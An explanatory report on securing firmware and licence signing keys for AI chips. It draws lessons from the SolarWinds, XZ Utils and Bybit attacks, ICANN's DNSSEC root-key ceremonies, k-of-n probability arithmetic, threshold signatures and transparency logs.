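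According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but the hackers broke into fewer than 100 of them through it. Some customers never installed the update, others ran it on servers without internet access, and the hackers ignored most of the rest. The company had an interest in a low figure and based its estimate on a sample of network records, but the White House's count in early 2021, reported in CSIS's *Lessons Learned from a Cyberattack*, was similar, at about 100 private-sector organisations and nine federal agencies.

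The security company FireEye found the malicious SolarWinds updates in December 2020 while investigating a breach of its own network, about nine months after SolarWinds began sending them out. Neither SolarWinds nor its customers' signature checks had exposed them.

### XZ Utils' trusted contributor

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that comes with most versions of Linux. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, the first of many. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs how this person gained control of the releases.

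In spring 2022 two other accounts, probably fake, began complaining to Collin about slow progress and urging him to hand the project to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of that year Tan could add code directly, and in March 2023 Tan published a first release. Fedora, a Linux distribution, added Tan's public key to its package in May 2023 to check later releases, as Persson noted on a Fedora mailing list.

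In February 2024 Tan added a backdoor to XZ Utils. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as hard-to-read test data. The part that activated it appeared only in the release archive, the package that Linux distributions download and compile. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let its owner run commands on a server without logging in. In *xz backdoor*, Collin (writing as Larhzu, 2024) confirmed that Tan had created and signed both affected archives. A distribution that checked the signatures would have accepted the archives, because Tan had signed them with the expected key.

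Andres Freund, a software developer, found the backdoor after noticing slow remote logins on computers running a development version of the Linux distribution Debian. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) explained that the logins were using a lot of processor time and that a failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. He traced both symptoms to XZ Utils, warned Linux distributors privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

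Others had seen clues without recognising them. Testers of Red Hat's Linux distributions reported Valgrind errors on 4 March, and Tan responded with a misleading fix and then a new version of the backdoor. An account that had contributed code in 2023 returned to urge Debian to adopt the new version. When Freund raised the alarm, the backdoor had been public for 33 days and had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux, but one that ran faster might have spread much further.

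### Bybit's three approvals

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, kept much of its customers' ether in a wallet that required at least three people to approve any transaction. It handled these approvals through a website run by another company, Safe. In The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), Safe said attackers took over a developer's laptop on 4 February 2025. The developer was one of very few employees with higher access. The attackers used stolen login sessions to bypass Safe's multi-factor authentication and, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, timed their activity to match the developer's working hours. They then altered the website to mislead Bybit's staff while working normally for other customers.

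On 21 February Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two other executives approved what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts, but the request they signed gave attackers control of the wallet. According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, the chief financial officer phoned Zhou half an hour later to say that all the ether was gone. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated, had found no compromise of Bybit's own systems at the time of its report, which DL News saw.

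Three authorised people signed, as the k-of-n rule required, and the attackers needed none of their private keys. The rule failed to stop the attack because the approvals were not independent. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (Trail of Bits, 2025) points out that all the signers used the same compromised website. If each of three people has a separate 5% chance of being fooled, all three will be fooled about once in 8,000 attempts. But if one altered website fools everyone who looks at it, requiring ten approvals instead of three makes little difference.

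The signers had a second source of information in the hardware wallets they used for each approval. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds a signing key and may have its own screen. According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they signed without checking the full details on the device. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what wallets would have displayed for the genuine and altered requests. The two displays differed slightly, but much of the content was code that people can't read, and Bybit had approved a similar-looking transaction in January.

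In CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou says that he was the last to sign and that the transaction was masked. The earlier approvals may have reassured him. A third signature adds much less protection if the third signer treats the first two as evidence that someone has already checked the transaction.

### Which controls would have helped

The table judges seven controls against the three attacks, assuming that people had carried out each control properly and nothing else had changed.

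| Control | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Bybit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second person reviews each code change | No | Possibly | Possibly, on Safe's website |
| Different people write and sign the release | No | Yes, if the signer also builds it | No |
| Approvers check an independent display | No | No | Yes, if they can read it |
| Someone else rebuilds the software and compares | Yes | Only by comparing with the public source | Possibly |
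| The build system signs a record of each build (SLSA) | Possibly | Partly | Possibly |
| Staff vetting | No | Possibly | No |
| The two-person rule for nuclear weapons | No | Probably | Only if both people can read the request |

Two-person review would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because reviewers would have approved clean source code before the build server altered it. The Intercept (2024) reported that by the time of the XZ Utils attack, Tan could add code without anyone's approval. Had the project required Collin's approval, he would have been reviewing unreadable test files from someone he had worked with for two years. The timeline lists Collin as the person who committed a change on 28 February 2024 that disabled a security feature through a tiny error. He may have missed the error, or Tan may have forged the attribution.

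A rule requiring approval from any two contributors would have been even weaker, because the attackers could have used one of their other accounts as the second reviewer. A chipmaker knows who its employees are, so it is less vulnerable to this tactic. At Safe, requiring a second approval for changes to the live website would have made the theft harder, since the attackers might then have needed a second employee's access.

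**Separating author and signer** helps only if the signer does more than sign the finished file. Tan wrote the malicious code, built the archive and signed it. If Collin had built the archive himself from the public repository, it would not have contained the part that activated the backdoor. But if he had only signed Tan's archive, he would have been in the same position as SolarWinds, which signed whatever its build server produced.

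**Reproducible builds**, the identical files that the Caliptra project aims for, address that weakness. Ordinary builds from the same source code often differ because the compiler adds the date or processes files in a different order, so developers have to remove such variations first. The company can then compile each release on separate machines, A and B, and apply a simple rule:

sign only if Hash(build from A) = Hash(build from B)

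The SolarWinds hackers altered only the output of the build server, so a clean second machine would have produced a different hash. SolarWinds now builds its software in three environments with separate login credentials and compares the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three.

Rebuilding XZ from Tan's archive would not have exposed the backdoor, because it would have reproduced the backdoor exactly. People needed to compare the archive with the public repository, which is difficult because release archives routinely contain extra files that developers generate during packaging. Arch Linux, another distribution, began building directly from the repository on the day Freund gave his private warning. Tan's second contribution to the project, in November 2021, had fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

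For AI chips, the main obstacle is secrecy, because outsiders can't rebuild proprietary GPU firmware. The maker could get some of the benefit by having two internal teams with separate administrators build each release. It could also let an outside auditor rebuild the firmware under a confidentiality agreement, which would give a regulator more reason to trust the result. Neither arrangement detects a backdoor already in the source code.

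**Signed build records** show where a file came from. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework that Google introduced in 2021, describes how to produce them. Each record names the source code, build system and build instructions, and includes the hash of the finished file. SLSA's first build level only requires a record to exist. The second requires a dedicated build service to create and sign it. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and to keep the key that signs the records away from build steps that developers control.

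A distribution that accepted only archives with a record from an approved build service would have rejected Tan's archive. Tan would then have had to put the whole backdoor in the public repository, where people were more likely to see it. At SolarWinds, the hackers controlled the machine that would have produced the record, so they could have made a validly signed record that named the clean source code. SLSA would have helped only if SolarWinds had used an isolated build service that the hackers could not alter. Build records need their own signing key, and whoever controls the build service can misuse that key as the hackers misused SolarWinds' signing process.

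Safe could have published a similar record for its website code, and Bybit could have compared the live site against it before each approval. The check would have to run outside the website, since an attacker who controls a page can also alter any check that runs on it. Rivas and colleagues similarly note that having browsers accept only a known version of a script would have blocked the attack only if the attackers had been unable to change the page that specified the version.

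Bybit's signers each needed an independent display, a second device showing in plain words what their signature would do. Some hardware wallets can display a request in readable form, but Rivas and colleagues found that the standard format can't readably describe one complex instruction nested inside another. They argue that Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that permitted only the kinds of transfer it needed, since those would have been easy to display.

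This suggests that licences and policy updates are easier to approve safely than firmware. A small screen can display "chip 4071, 2,160 hours" or "maximum cluster size 64", but for a firmware image of several megabytes it can show only a hash. Approvers cannot check a hash without another to compare it with, so they need one from an independent rebuild, which should run on a different computer from the one that submits the release.

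Automatic limits can back up the human approvers. Rivas and colleagues suggest an internal service that checks each transaction against fixed rules, and the Wilson Center recommends a delay before large withdrawals take effect. A licensing authority could similarly configure its HSM to reject any licence longer than 90 days or any cluster limit outside an agreed range. For firmware, automatic checks can catch the wrong chip model or a suspicious jump in the version number, but they can't determine whether the code is malicious. A compulsory delay would give outsiders time to examine a release, but it would leave chips exposed for longer when the release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

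### Insiders and the two-person rule

Tan started as an outsider and became an insider, but chip and AI companies have also had trouble with people they hired. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he took more than 2,000 confidential pages between May 2022 and April 2023. He was secretly working for two Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets for Chinese companies* (2026).

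The case was about copied documents, and these accounts of it mention no signing authority. The same is true of other prominent cases. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former engineer at the chip-equipment maker ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing confidential technology to Russia. The next month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three former employees of the chipmaker TSMC over secrets about its most advanced production process.

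A case at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was closer to the risk posed by signing, because the insider interfered with a system instead of copying from it. In 2024 the company said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously disrupting the training of one of its AI models. It said its commercial models were unaffected, and it later sued him. Public accounts don't mention a signing key in this case either.

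There seems to be no publicly documented case of an employee at a chip or AI company misusing authority to sign firmware. This is only weak reassurance. Theft can be exposed when copied files turn up at a competitor, but a malicious release carries the same valid signature as any other, and a company that found one internally might not announce it.

**Staff vetting** addresses only part of the problem. XZ Utils did no background checks, and a request for proof of identity might have deterred Tan. However, a state intelligence service could probably supply a convincing person with real papers. The Safe developer was apparently honest and fell for a trick. Checks at hiring also can't predict what people will do later. Google hired Ding in 2019, about three years before he began copying files. Chipmakers that vet release approvers would have to repeat the checks, which is expensive and intrusive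 but feasible for a group of perhaps ten or twenty people.

The US military combines repeated checks with a **two-person rule** for nuclear weapons. At least two authorised people must be present for any task that gives access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other. In the underground centres that control Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn launch switches that are too far apart for one person to reach both, and they must do so at the same time. The officers also check a launch order against codes stored in their own safe, so they don't have to trust the message alone. A launch normally also requires action by a second crew in another centre.

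Bybit met the rule's requirement for several authorised people, but not its requirement that each be able to recognise a wrong action. A chipmaker whose approvers see only a hash would have the same problem, however many it appointed. At XZ Utils, the rule would have stopped Tan from preparing a release alone, provided the second person understood the packaging process. It would not have helped SolarWinds, because the hackers worked remotely inside a machine that built software with no one present.

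The rule also depends on people taking it seriously. Prosecutors alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance to make it look as if he was at work while he was in China. If a signing room relied on badges to prove that two people were present, one person could scan both. Cameras would help, as would requiring each approver to use a personal device that the other can't operate.

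The two-person rule guards against misuse by the people who handle nuclear weapons, but the US president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. A chipmaker's approval rule could have a similar gap if its chief executive can replace the approvers or order them to sign. The 2026 inquiries into Nvidia have not established whether its chief executive has either power. A company could close this gap by requiring a board vote to change the list of approvers and a waiting period before each change takes effect.

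## The internet's root key: custody shared among many people

Nvidia has not said how many people must approve a signature on its firmware. ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, publishes the equivalent number for its most important key, along with the script and video of each occasion its staff use it. Since 2010, staff have needed volunteers from outside the organisation to unlock the key.

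### What the key signs

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. To look up example.org, a program called a resolver, usually run by an internet provider, asks the root servers where to find .org, then asks .org's servers where to find example.org. The original system had no strong defence against false answers, so engineers added DNSSEC, a set of extensions that digitally sign answers. The root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org and .fr, contains a signed fingerprint of .org's key, and .org's servers publish a signed fingerprint of example.org's key. A resolver therefore needs to know only the root's public key, called its trust anchor, in advance.

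The root has two key pairs, arranged much like a chipmaker's offline root key and its subordinate keys. The zone-signing key signs the root zone whenever its contents change. The key-signing key signs only the short list of public keys that resolvers should accept for the root, including the zone-signing key.

According to ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the ICANN affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) holds the key-signing key, and the US company Verisign holds the working key and publishes the root zone. Nobody who helps control one key may help control the other.

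This separation limits the damage if the working key leaks, but it does not require both organisations to approve each change. Verisign could sign a false root zone without PTI's help until PTI's signatures on the working key ran out. Each signature lasts at most 21 days, but PTI supplies three months' worth at once. Someone who stole the key-signing key could approve a working key of their own, though they would also have to intercept a resolver's traffic to give it false answers.

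### A signing ceremony

PTI normally holds a ceremony four times a year at one of two guarded sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Both sites have HSMs containing the key, and each has its own panel of seven Crypto Officers. The officers are volunteers from the internet community who cannot be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign.

At least seven people in four roles must cooperate to use the key. An administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together. Two safe controllers open the two safes, one containing the HSMs and the other safe deposit boxes. Three Crypto Officers unlock their boxes with their metal keys and take out smartcards in sealed, numbered bags. Staff connect an HSM to a laptop that has no hard disk and starts from a disc. The people in the room can compare the disc's hash with a published value.

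The officers insert their cards one at a time to activate the HSM. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the same PIN for every card and prints it, so the protection comes from custody of the cards. (IANA, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, is the function that PTI performs.) Enough officers must stay in the room while the HSM is active.

Verisign sends its public working keys for the coming quarter in advance. Staff must confirm either that these follow from the previous set or that a recognised Verisign representative vouches for them through a separate channel. The HSM then signs them, and staff seal the equipment in new bags and return it to the safes. Because the HSM is signing a short list of keys that someone can check independently, the officers are much more likely to spot a substitution than Bybit's executives were.

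The volunteers also act as witnesses. Under *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they are expected to tell the wider community whether staff conducted the ceremony properly. Cameras record the rooms, and the operator keeps its logs on site for at least a year and in an archive for another ten. IANA's policy describes *undetected* theft or misuse of the key as "completely unacceptable", which helps explain why so much of the procedure consists of seals, witnesses and records.

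An officer takes home a box key, while the card stays in the building. A burglar who robbed three officers would still have to get into the site. However, PTI controls the site, which holds both the cards and the HSM, so the officers' protection against PTI itself amounts to locked boxes, seals and cameras. These would make it hard for PTI to use the root key secretly, but would not prevent it from using the key without the officers.

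Another seven volunteers, the Recovery Key Share Holders, protect the backups. PTI stores encrypted copies of the root key at both sites. The key that decrypts them exists outside the HSMs only as seven shares on smartcards, which the holders keep in different parts of the world. Any five shares can reconstruct it. Each holder has to prove every year that the card is still in its sealed bag. If staff lose track of a backup while carrying a new key between sites, the policy requires them to treat that key as compromised and never use it.

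### Replacing a key that everyone else stores

ICANN can create a new root key in an afternoon, but resolvers worldwide store the public half of the old one. Many update automatically, trusting a new root key after seeing it signed by the old key for 30 days. Others depend on a software update or an administrator making the change. A resolver that misses the replacement can no longer validate the root, so its users may lose access to most of the internet.

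ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time on 11 October 2017. It generated the new key in October 2016 and added it to the root zone in July 2017. By then, some resolvers had begun reporting which trust anchors they held, and their reports suggested that a small share still had only the old key. According to CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017), the data gave a minimum estimate of how many resolvers would fail, and there was no urgent security reason to change the key. ICANN postponed the change by a year.

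The delayed rollover of the root key went ahead on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption. Arends's ICANN slides, *Root Zone KSK Rollover update*, listed two outages that the change might have caused, at the Irish provider eir and at Consolidated Communications in Vermont. ICANN could delay the change because nobody had stolen the old key. After a theft, it would have had to weigh the risk of breaking resolvers against the risk of forged answers.

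The second replacement took place on 11 October 2026, after the new key had been in the root zone for 21 months. Four days later, ICANN said the change had gone as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 by publishing it marked as revoked, so that resolvers stop trusting it.

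IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives three years as the ideal interval between key replacements, but each of the first two keys was used for signing for about eight years. IANA generated another key in 2023 but never used it, and made a replacement the next year when it introduced a new type of HSM. Rotation takes IANA this long with one key, a public timetable and no opponents among its users, so a chipmaker's promise of frequent rotation across a million chips deserves some scepticism.

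ICANN also plans to create a temporary trust anchor within 48 hours if the key is lost or stolen. If the key were lost, Verisign would still have at least 33 days of signatures to use, and resolver operators would get at least 30 days' notice to install the new anchor. The remaining signatures would give little protection after a theft, because the thief could forge answers during the same period.

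### A jammed safe and a pandemic

In February 2020, staff preparing for a ceremony in El Segundo found that the lock on one of the safes had failed. ICANN postponed the ceremony from 12 to 16 February while locksmiths drilled the safe open. The delay did no harm because the ceremony was to approve keys for April to June. If each ceremony had approved keys for only the following day, one broken lock could have put every validating resolver at risk.

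Weeks later, the pandemic prevented officers from travelling. A ceremony needs only three of the seven officers, but the travel restrictions affected all of them. For the ceremony on 23 April 2020, officers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff in advance and watched by video. The staff therefore had everything they needed to use the signing key. They had the officers' consent and worked in public view, but the outside quorum depended on their good conduct that day.

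They also made sure they would not have to repeat this soon. On 7 April IANA had changed its policy so that PTI could sign further ahead in an emergency and hold back the extra signatures until they were due. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that the April ceremony covered three quarters instead of one, up to March 2021. The next, in February 2021, covered another three, so two ceremonies kept the root signed for 18 months.

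The stockpile solved the problem but gave PTI less control. If PTI had found a reason to stop approving Verisign's keys, it would have had to destroy signatures it had already made. A licensing authority could also prepare for a crisis by signing a year of chip licences and locking them up. But stolen licences would let the chips they name keep running, whereas the root's stockpile held only signatures on public keys, which are useless to a thief without Verisign's private keys.

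### The arithmetic of k-of-n

Suppose that each of *n* holders has an independent probability *p* of being compromised in a given year, and any *k* of them can sign. The probability that enough of them fall to a thief is:

P(misuse) = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* holders from *n*. With three of seven and *p* = 1%, the chance that exactly three are compromised is 35 × 0.01³ × 0.99⁴, or 0.00336%. The chance of four or more adds very little, so the chance that at least three are compromised is about 0.0034%, or one in 29,000.

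The same formula gives the probability of lockout, which happens when too few holders are available to sign. In this case *q*, the chance that a holder is unavailable, replaces *p*, and the sum starts at *n* − *k* + 1. For three of seven, at least five holders must be unavailable. If *q* is also 1%, this happens about once in 480 million attempts. People fall ill, travel and lose things more often than spies recruit them, so 10% is a more cautious assumption, which gives a lockout risk of 0.018%.

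| Rule | Misuse, if each holder has a 1% chance of compromise | Lockout, if each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.86% |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 29,000 | 0.018% |
| 4 of 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 480 million | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 52% |

Adding holders without raising *k* makes misuse more likely, because a thief has more people to choose from. ICANN's different rules for its two panels make sense. It needs the officers four times a year, so it chose three of seven, which makes lockout unlikely. It hopes never to need the recovery holders, so it can accept more risk of lockout in return for much better protection against theft.

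ICANN claims in its practice statement that the chance of finding a colluding group is below one in a million, even if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. The officers alone don't provide that much protection, because at 5% the chance that at least three of the seven are dishonest is 0.38%, or one in 270. The rest comes from the staff. Either of two people can open each safe, so the chance that at least one of them is dishonest is 9.75%. Requiring a dishonest controller for both safes reduces the overall chance to one in 28,000. Also requiring a dishonest administrator and a dishonest witness reduces it to one in 1.4 million if three people hold each role, but only to about one in 810,000 if four do, so the claim depends on keeping those groups small.

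All these figures assume that each holder is compromised independently. Suppose instead that there is a 0.1% chance each year that an intruder, a corrupt director or a court order compromises everyone who works for one employer. If that employer supplies all seven holders, the risk of misuse rises from 0.0034% to about 0.10%, roughly 30 times higher. The risk is the same if it employs only three of them, because three can sign.

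The risk of lockout is less sensitive to a partial overlap in employers. With the same 0.1% chance that an event removes everyone at the employer, the risk rises from 0.018% to 0.12% if all seven keyholders work there. If only three do, at least two of the other four would also have to be absent, and the risk is 0.023%. A pandemic can keep everyone away, whoever employs them, so the estimate of one lockout in 5,700 attempts, which assumes independent absences, would have been little use to ICANN in April 2020.

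For jurisdictions, a limit on the number of holders in each country is more useful than a probability. A government that can compel *k* holders can obtain a signature, and one that can detain *n* − *k* + 1 can prevent it. To rule out both, no country should have more than the smaller of *k* − 1 and *n* − *k* holders. If signing requires three of seven holders, the limit is two per country, so the holders must come from at least four countries. If it requires four of seven, the limit is three holders per country, and three countries are enough.

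If all the HSMs come from one maker, a flaw in them could let a thief extract the key without any of the holders' cards. Using two makes protects against a fault that disables one of them, but if each HSM contains the whole key, a thief can attack whichever make is weaker.

### Unlocking a key or never assembling it

That last weakness arises because the officers' cards only authorise use of the key. Each HSM holds the whole key-signing key, and its software enforces the requirement for three cards. Secret sharing and threshold signatures enforce such a requirement mathematically instead.

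Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. For a two-of-three rule, the person dividing the secret chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret, and gives each holder one point on it. Any two points determine the line, and so the secret. Infinitely many lines pass through one point, so a single holder learns nothing about the secret. In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. With the prime 11, a secret of 7 and the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, the shares are *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 2 and *f*(3) = 5. The first two holders recover the secret by calculating 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 7. For a rule that needs *k* holders, the line becomes a curve of degree *k* − 1.

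This suits a backup, because nobody needs the secret until a disaster. It works poorly for weekly signing, because the machine that combines the shares briefly has the whole key and could keep a copy. Threshold signatures avoid this risk by having each holder compute part of the signature from their own share.

The method works neatly with Schnorr signatures, a type in which the signing key *s* appears only once:

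*z* = *r* + *c* × *s*

Here *r* is a fresh random number, *c* is a hash that depends on the message, and *z* is half of the finished signature. The other half is a value that anyone can use to check *r* without learning it. Any *k* holders can write *s* as a weighted sum of their shares, *s* = Σ *λᵢsᵢ*, where the weights *λᵢ* depend only on who takes part. Each holder *i* can therefore compute *zᵢ* = *rᵢ* + *c* × *λᵢ* × *sᵢ* without revealing their share, and adding the results gives *z*.

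FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020, is a two-round version of this idea. Each holder first commits to two random numbers, which prevents a dishonest participant from combining several signing sessions into a forgery. Holders must never reuse those numbers, because doing so can expose their shares. They can also create the shares together, so that the whole key never exists, even at the start. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for FROST in 2024. NIST is gathering threshold cryptography designs for public analysis but has not yet made one a federal standard.

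A chip can verify a threshold signature as it would an ordinary signature from one key, so its boot code doesn't need to account for how many people took part. The signature also doesn't show which holders signed, whereas separate signatures would leave a record of who approved a bad release. Existing chips may not accept signatures made with FROST, which are Schnorr signatures. Caliptra's boot code, for example, expects ECDSA together with LMS or ML-DSA. Threshold versions of ECDSA exist but are more complicated, and those for post-quantum methods are less mature.

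Threshold signing also moves the risk from one guarded room to several places. Each holder needs a secure device and must be able to judge what it is about to sign. Holders in different countries would not have to keep a complete key in any one country, which matters for proposals that make states the holders. But they would lose the cameras and witnesses that let outsiders watch a single ceremony, unless each holder ran its own ceremony.

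### What chip custodians could copy

A chipmaker could adopt much of ICANN's procedure fairly cheaply, since outside officers, two sites, published scripts and annual checks on recovery shares need perhaps a few dozen people. These measures would best suit the offline root key, which, like ICANN's, is used to sign a short list of subordinate keys a few times a year. Chipmakers could also copy a small precaution that ICANN's *Revised DPS for the Root Zone KSK* attributes to the volunteers. Officers whose cards were not needed during a ceremony can use them to deactivate the HSM afterwards, which shows that the spare cards still work.

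Firmware signing fits the model less well. ICANN's policy permits one routine use of its key, and an officer can compare this quarter's request with the last one. Every firmware release is different, so an officer at a firmware ceremony could not make that comparison. ICANN also tells its volunteers to expect 48 to 72 hours' notice of an emergency ceremony, which would be slow for a patch against an attack already in progress.

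The root's officers don't have to make political decisions either. In 2022, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to remove Russia's top-level domains from the root. ICANN refused, saying that its role was technical and neutral. The request concerned the contents of the zone, which the officers do not approve, so it did not require the agreement of three of them. The holders of a chip licence key would face such questions routinely, because the purpose of a licence is to decide which chips may run. Officers who disagreed with a decision could block it by refusing to attend, even though the attendance rule was designed to prevent theft.

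The root key still depends on the United States, despite the foreign volunteers. Both sites are on US territory and PTI is based in Los Angeles. When the system started in 2010, ICANN ran the key on behalf of the US Department of Commerce, whose oversight ended in 2016. At ICANN's meeting in Bali in October 2026, its chair, Tripti Sinha, said that the arrangement had since "endured technological and geopolitical change" (ICANN (2026)). That is fair, since there was no known misuse of the key in those ten years, but no US government publicly tried to take it either. A US authority that seized both sites could at least stop the ceremonies, wherever the officers lived.

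If resolver operators lost confidence in ICANN, they could install a different trust anchor, as they already do each time the root key is replaced. This gives ICANN a strong reason to behave well. An AI chip's owner can't replace the root key's fingerprint in the chip's fuses, so the people who hold that key need stronger outside checks than ICANN's officers provide.

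## Public logs of signed releases

ICANN can film every use of the root key because there are only a few each year. A chipmaker signs too many releases for that, but it could publish them in a transparency log, a list that nobody can secretly edit. Websites' certificates have appeared in such logs for years, largely because of a breach at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates.

### DigiNotar

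When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate that ties the site's name to a public key. Certificate authorities sign these certificates, and the Dutch company DigiNotar was one of many that browsers trusted. Any of them could sign a certificate for any site, so a break-in at DigiNotar could endanger Google's users in another country.

Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, published its final report, *Black Tulip*, in 2012. According to the report, an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and created the first fraudulent certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in an HSM, which staff unlocked with smartcards. But some keys appear to have stayed active so that the servers could sign routine lists automatically, and an intruder who controlled a server could use any active key.

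DigiNotar's automatic test for comparing issued certificates with its office records had stopped working, and when staff restored it on 19 July it exposed the fraud. Staff revoked the fraudulent certificates they found and believed by the end of the month that they had contained the problem, but they had missed one that covered Google's subdomains, including Gmail. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted a browser warning on a Google support forum. Chrome had blocked the page because it makes an extra check on Google's own certificates. By then, attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, but this count is only a rough guide to the number of people affected.

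Fox-IT identified 531 fraudulent certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with the logs. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. An independent auditor had checked DigiNotar every year, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

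Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency. A certificate authority submits each certificate to public logs, and a browser rejects any certificate that lacks evidence of submission. Chrome has required this for all new certificates since 2018. Google, which has the most to lose from a fraudulent certificate in its own name, can search the logs for one itself instead of relying on the certificate authority's own check, which failed at DigiNotar.

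### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A browser or a chip cannot download a whole log to look for one entry. Certificate Transparency solves this with a Merkle tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), from the IETF, an internet standards body, describes this as a binary tree in which each node above the bottom row is a hash of its children.

Suppose a log has eight entries, A to H. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing in pairs until one hash remains, called the root. The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

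To show that C is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: *h*(D), *h*(AB) and *h*(EFGH). Anyone who has C can then calculate:

*h*(CD) = Hash(*h*(C) ‖ *h*(D))

*h*(ABCD) = Hash(*h*(AB) ‖ *h*(CD))

root = Hash(*h*(ABCD) ‖ *h*(EFGH))

If the result matches the root in the checkpoint, C is in the log. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. For a log with *N* entries:

proof length = log₂ *N* hashes, rounded up

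A log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, compared with 32 megabytes for the hashes of all the entries. A log of a billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Suppose someone saved a checkpoint with root *h*(ABCD) when the log contained only A to D. After the log has grown to include E to H, the operator supplies *h*(EFGH), and the person combines the two hashes and compares the result with the new root. If the operator had altered or removed B, the new tree would contain a different *h*(ABCD) and the comparison would fail. If DigiNotar had kept its records this way, the intruder could not have edited them without contradicting any checkpoint saved elsewhere.

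### Phones and servers

Google applies the method to the operating system of its Pixel phones. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* describes a log with an entry for each factory image for the Pixel 6 and later models. Each entry contains the build's name and a hash of its contents. The log is meant to expose images signed with a stolen Google key. Such an image would have a valid signature but would be missing from the log, because Google publishes there in a separate step.

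The owner, not the phone, makes this check. In the simple version in Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page*, the owner connects the phone to a computer, reads the build name and hash from it, and runs a program that looks for them in the log. A malicious operating system could report the hash of a genuine image, so Google also offers a fuller procedure, though few owners are likely to follow either one.

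In 2026 Google extended logging to its production Android apps and some operating-system modules. Google calls a signature "a certificate of origin" and a log entry "a certificate of intent" in *Evolving Verifiable Trust*. Anything Google signed but did not log after 1 May 2026 was not meant for release, such as an internal test build or an insider's work.

Smaller developers can use Sigstore, a free service with a public log. A developer proves control of an account, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, signs the release and discards the signing key. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, although a thief who takes over the account can still sign. Tinfoil, a company that rents out private AI servers, uses Sigstore to publish the measurements its servers should report. Customers can compare these with the attestation from a live server.

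Apple goes further and makes the check compulsory. Its Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in a public log can read it. If an Apple employee signed a special version to spy on users, phones would send it no requests unless Apple also logged it. Apple also signs the phone's software, so it could remove the check with an update, but that update could be inspected on every phone that installed it.

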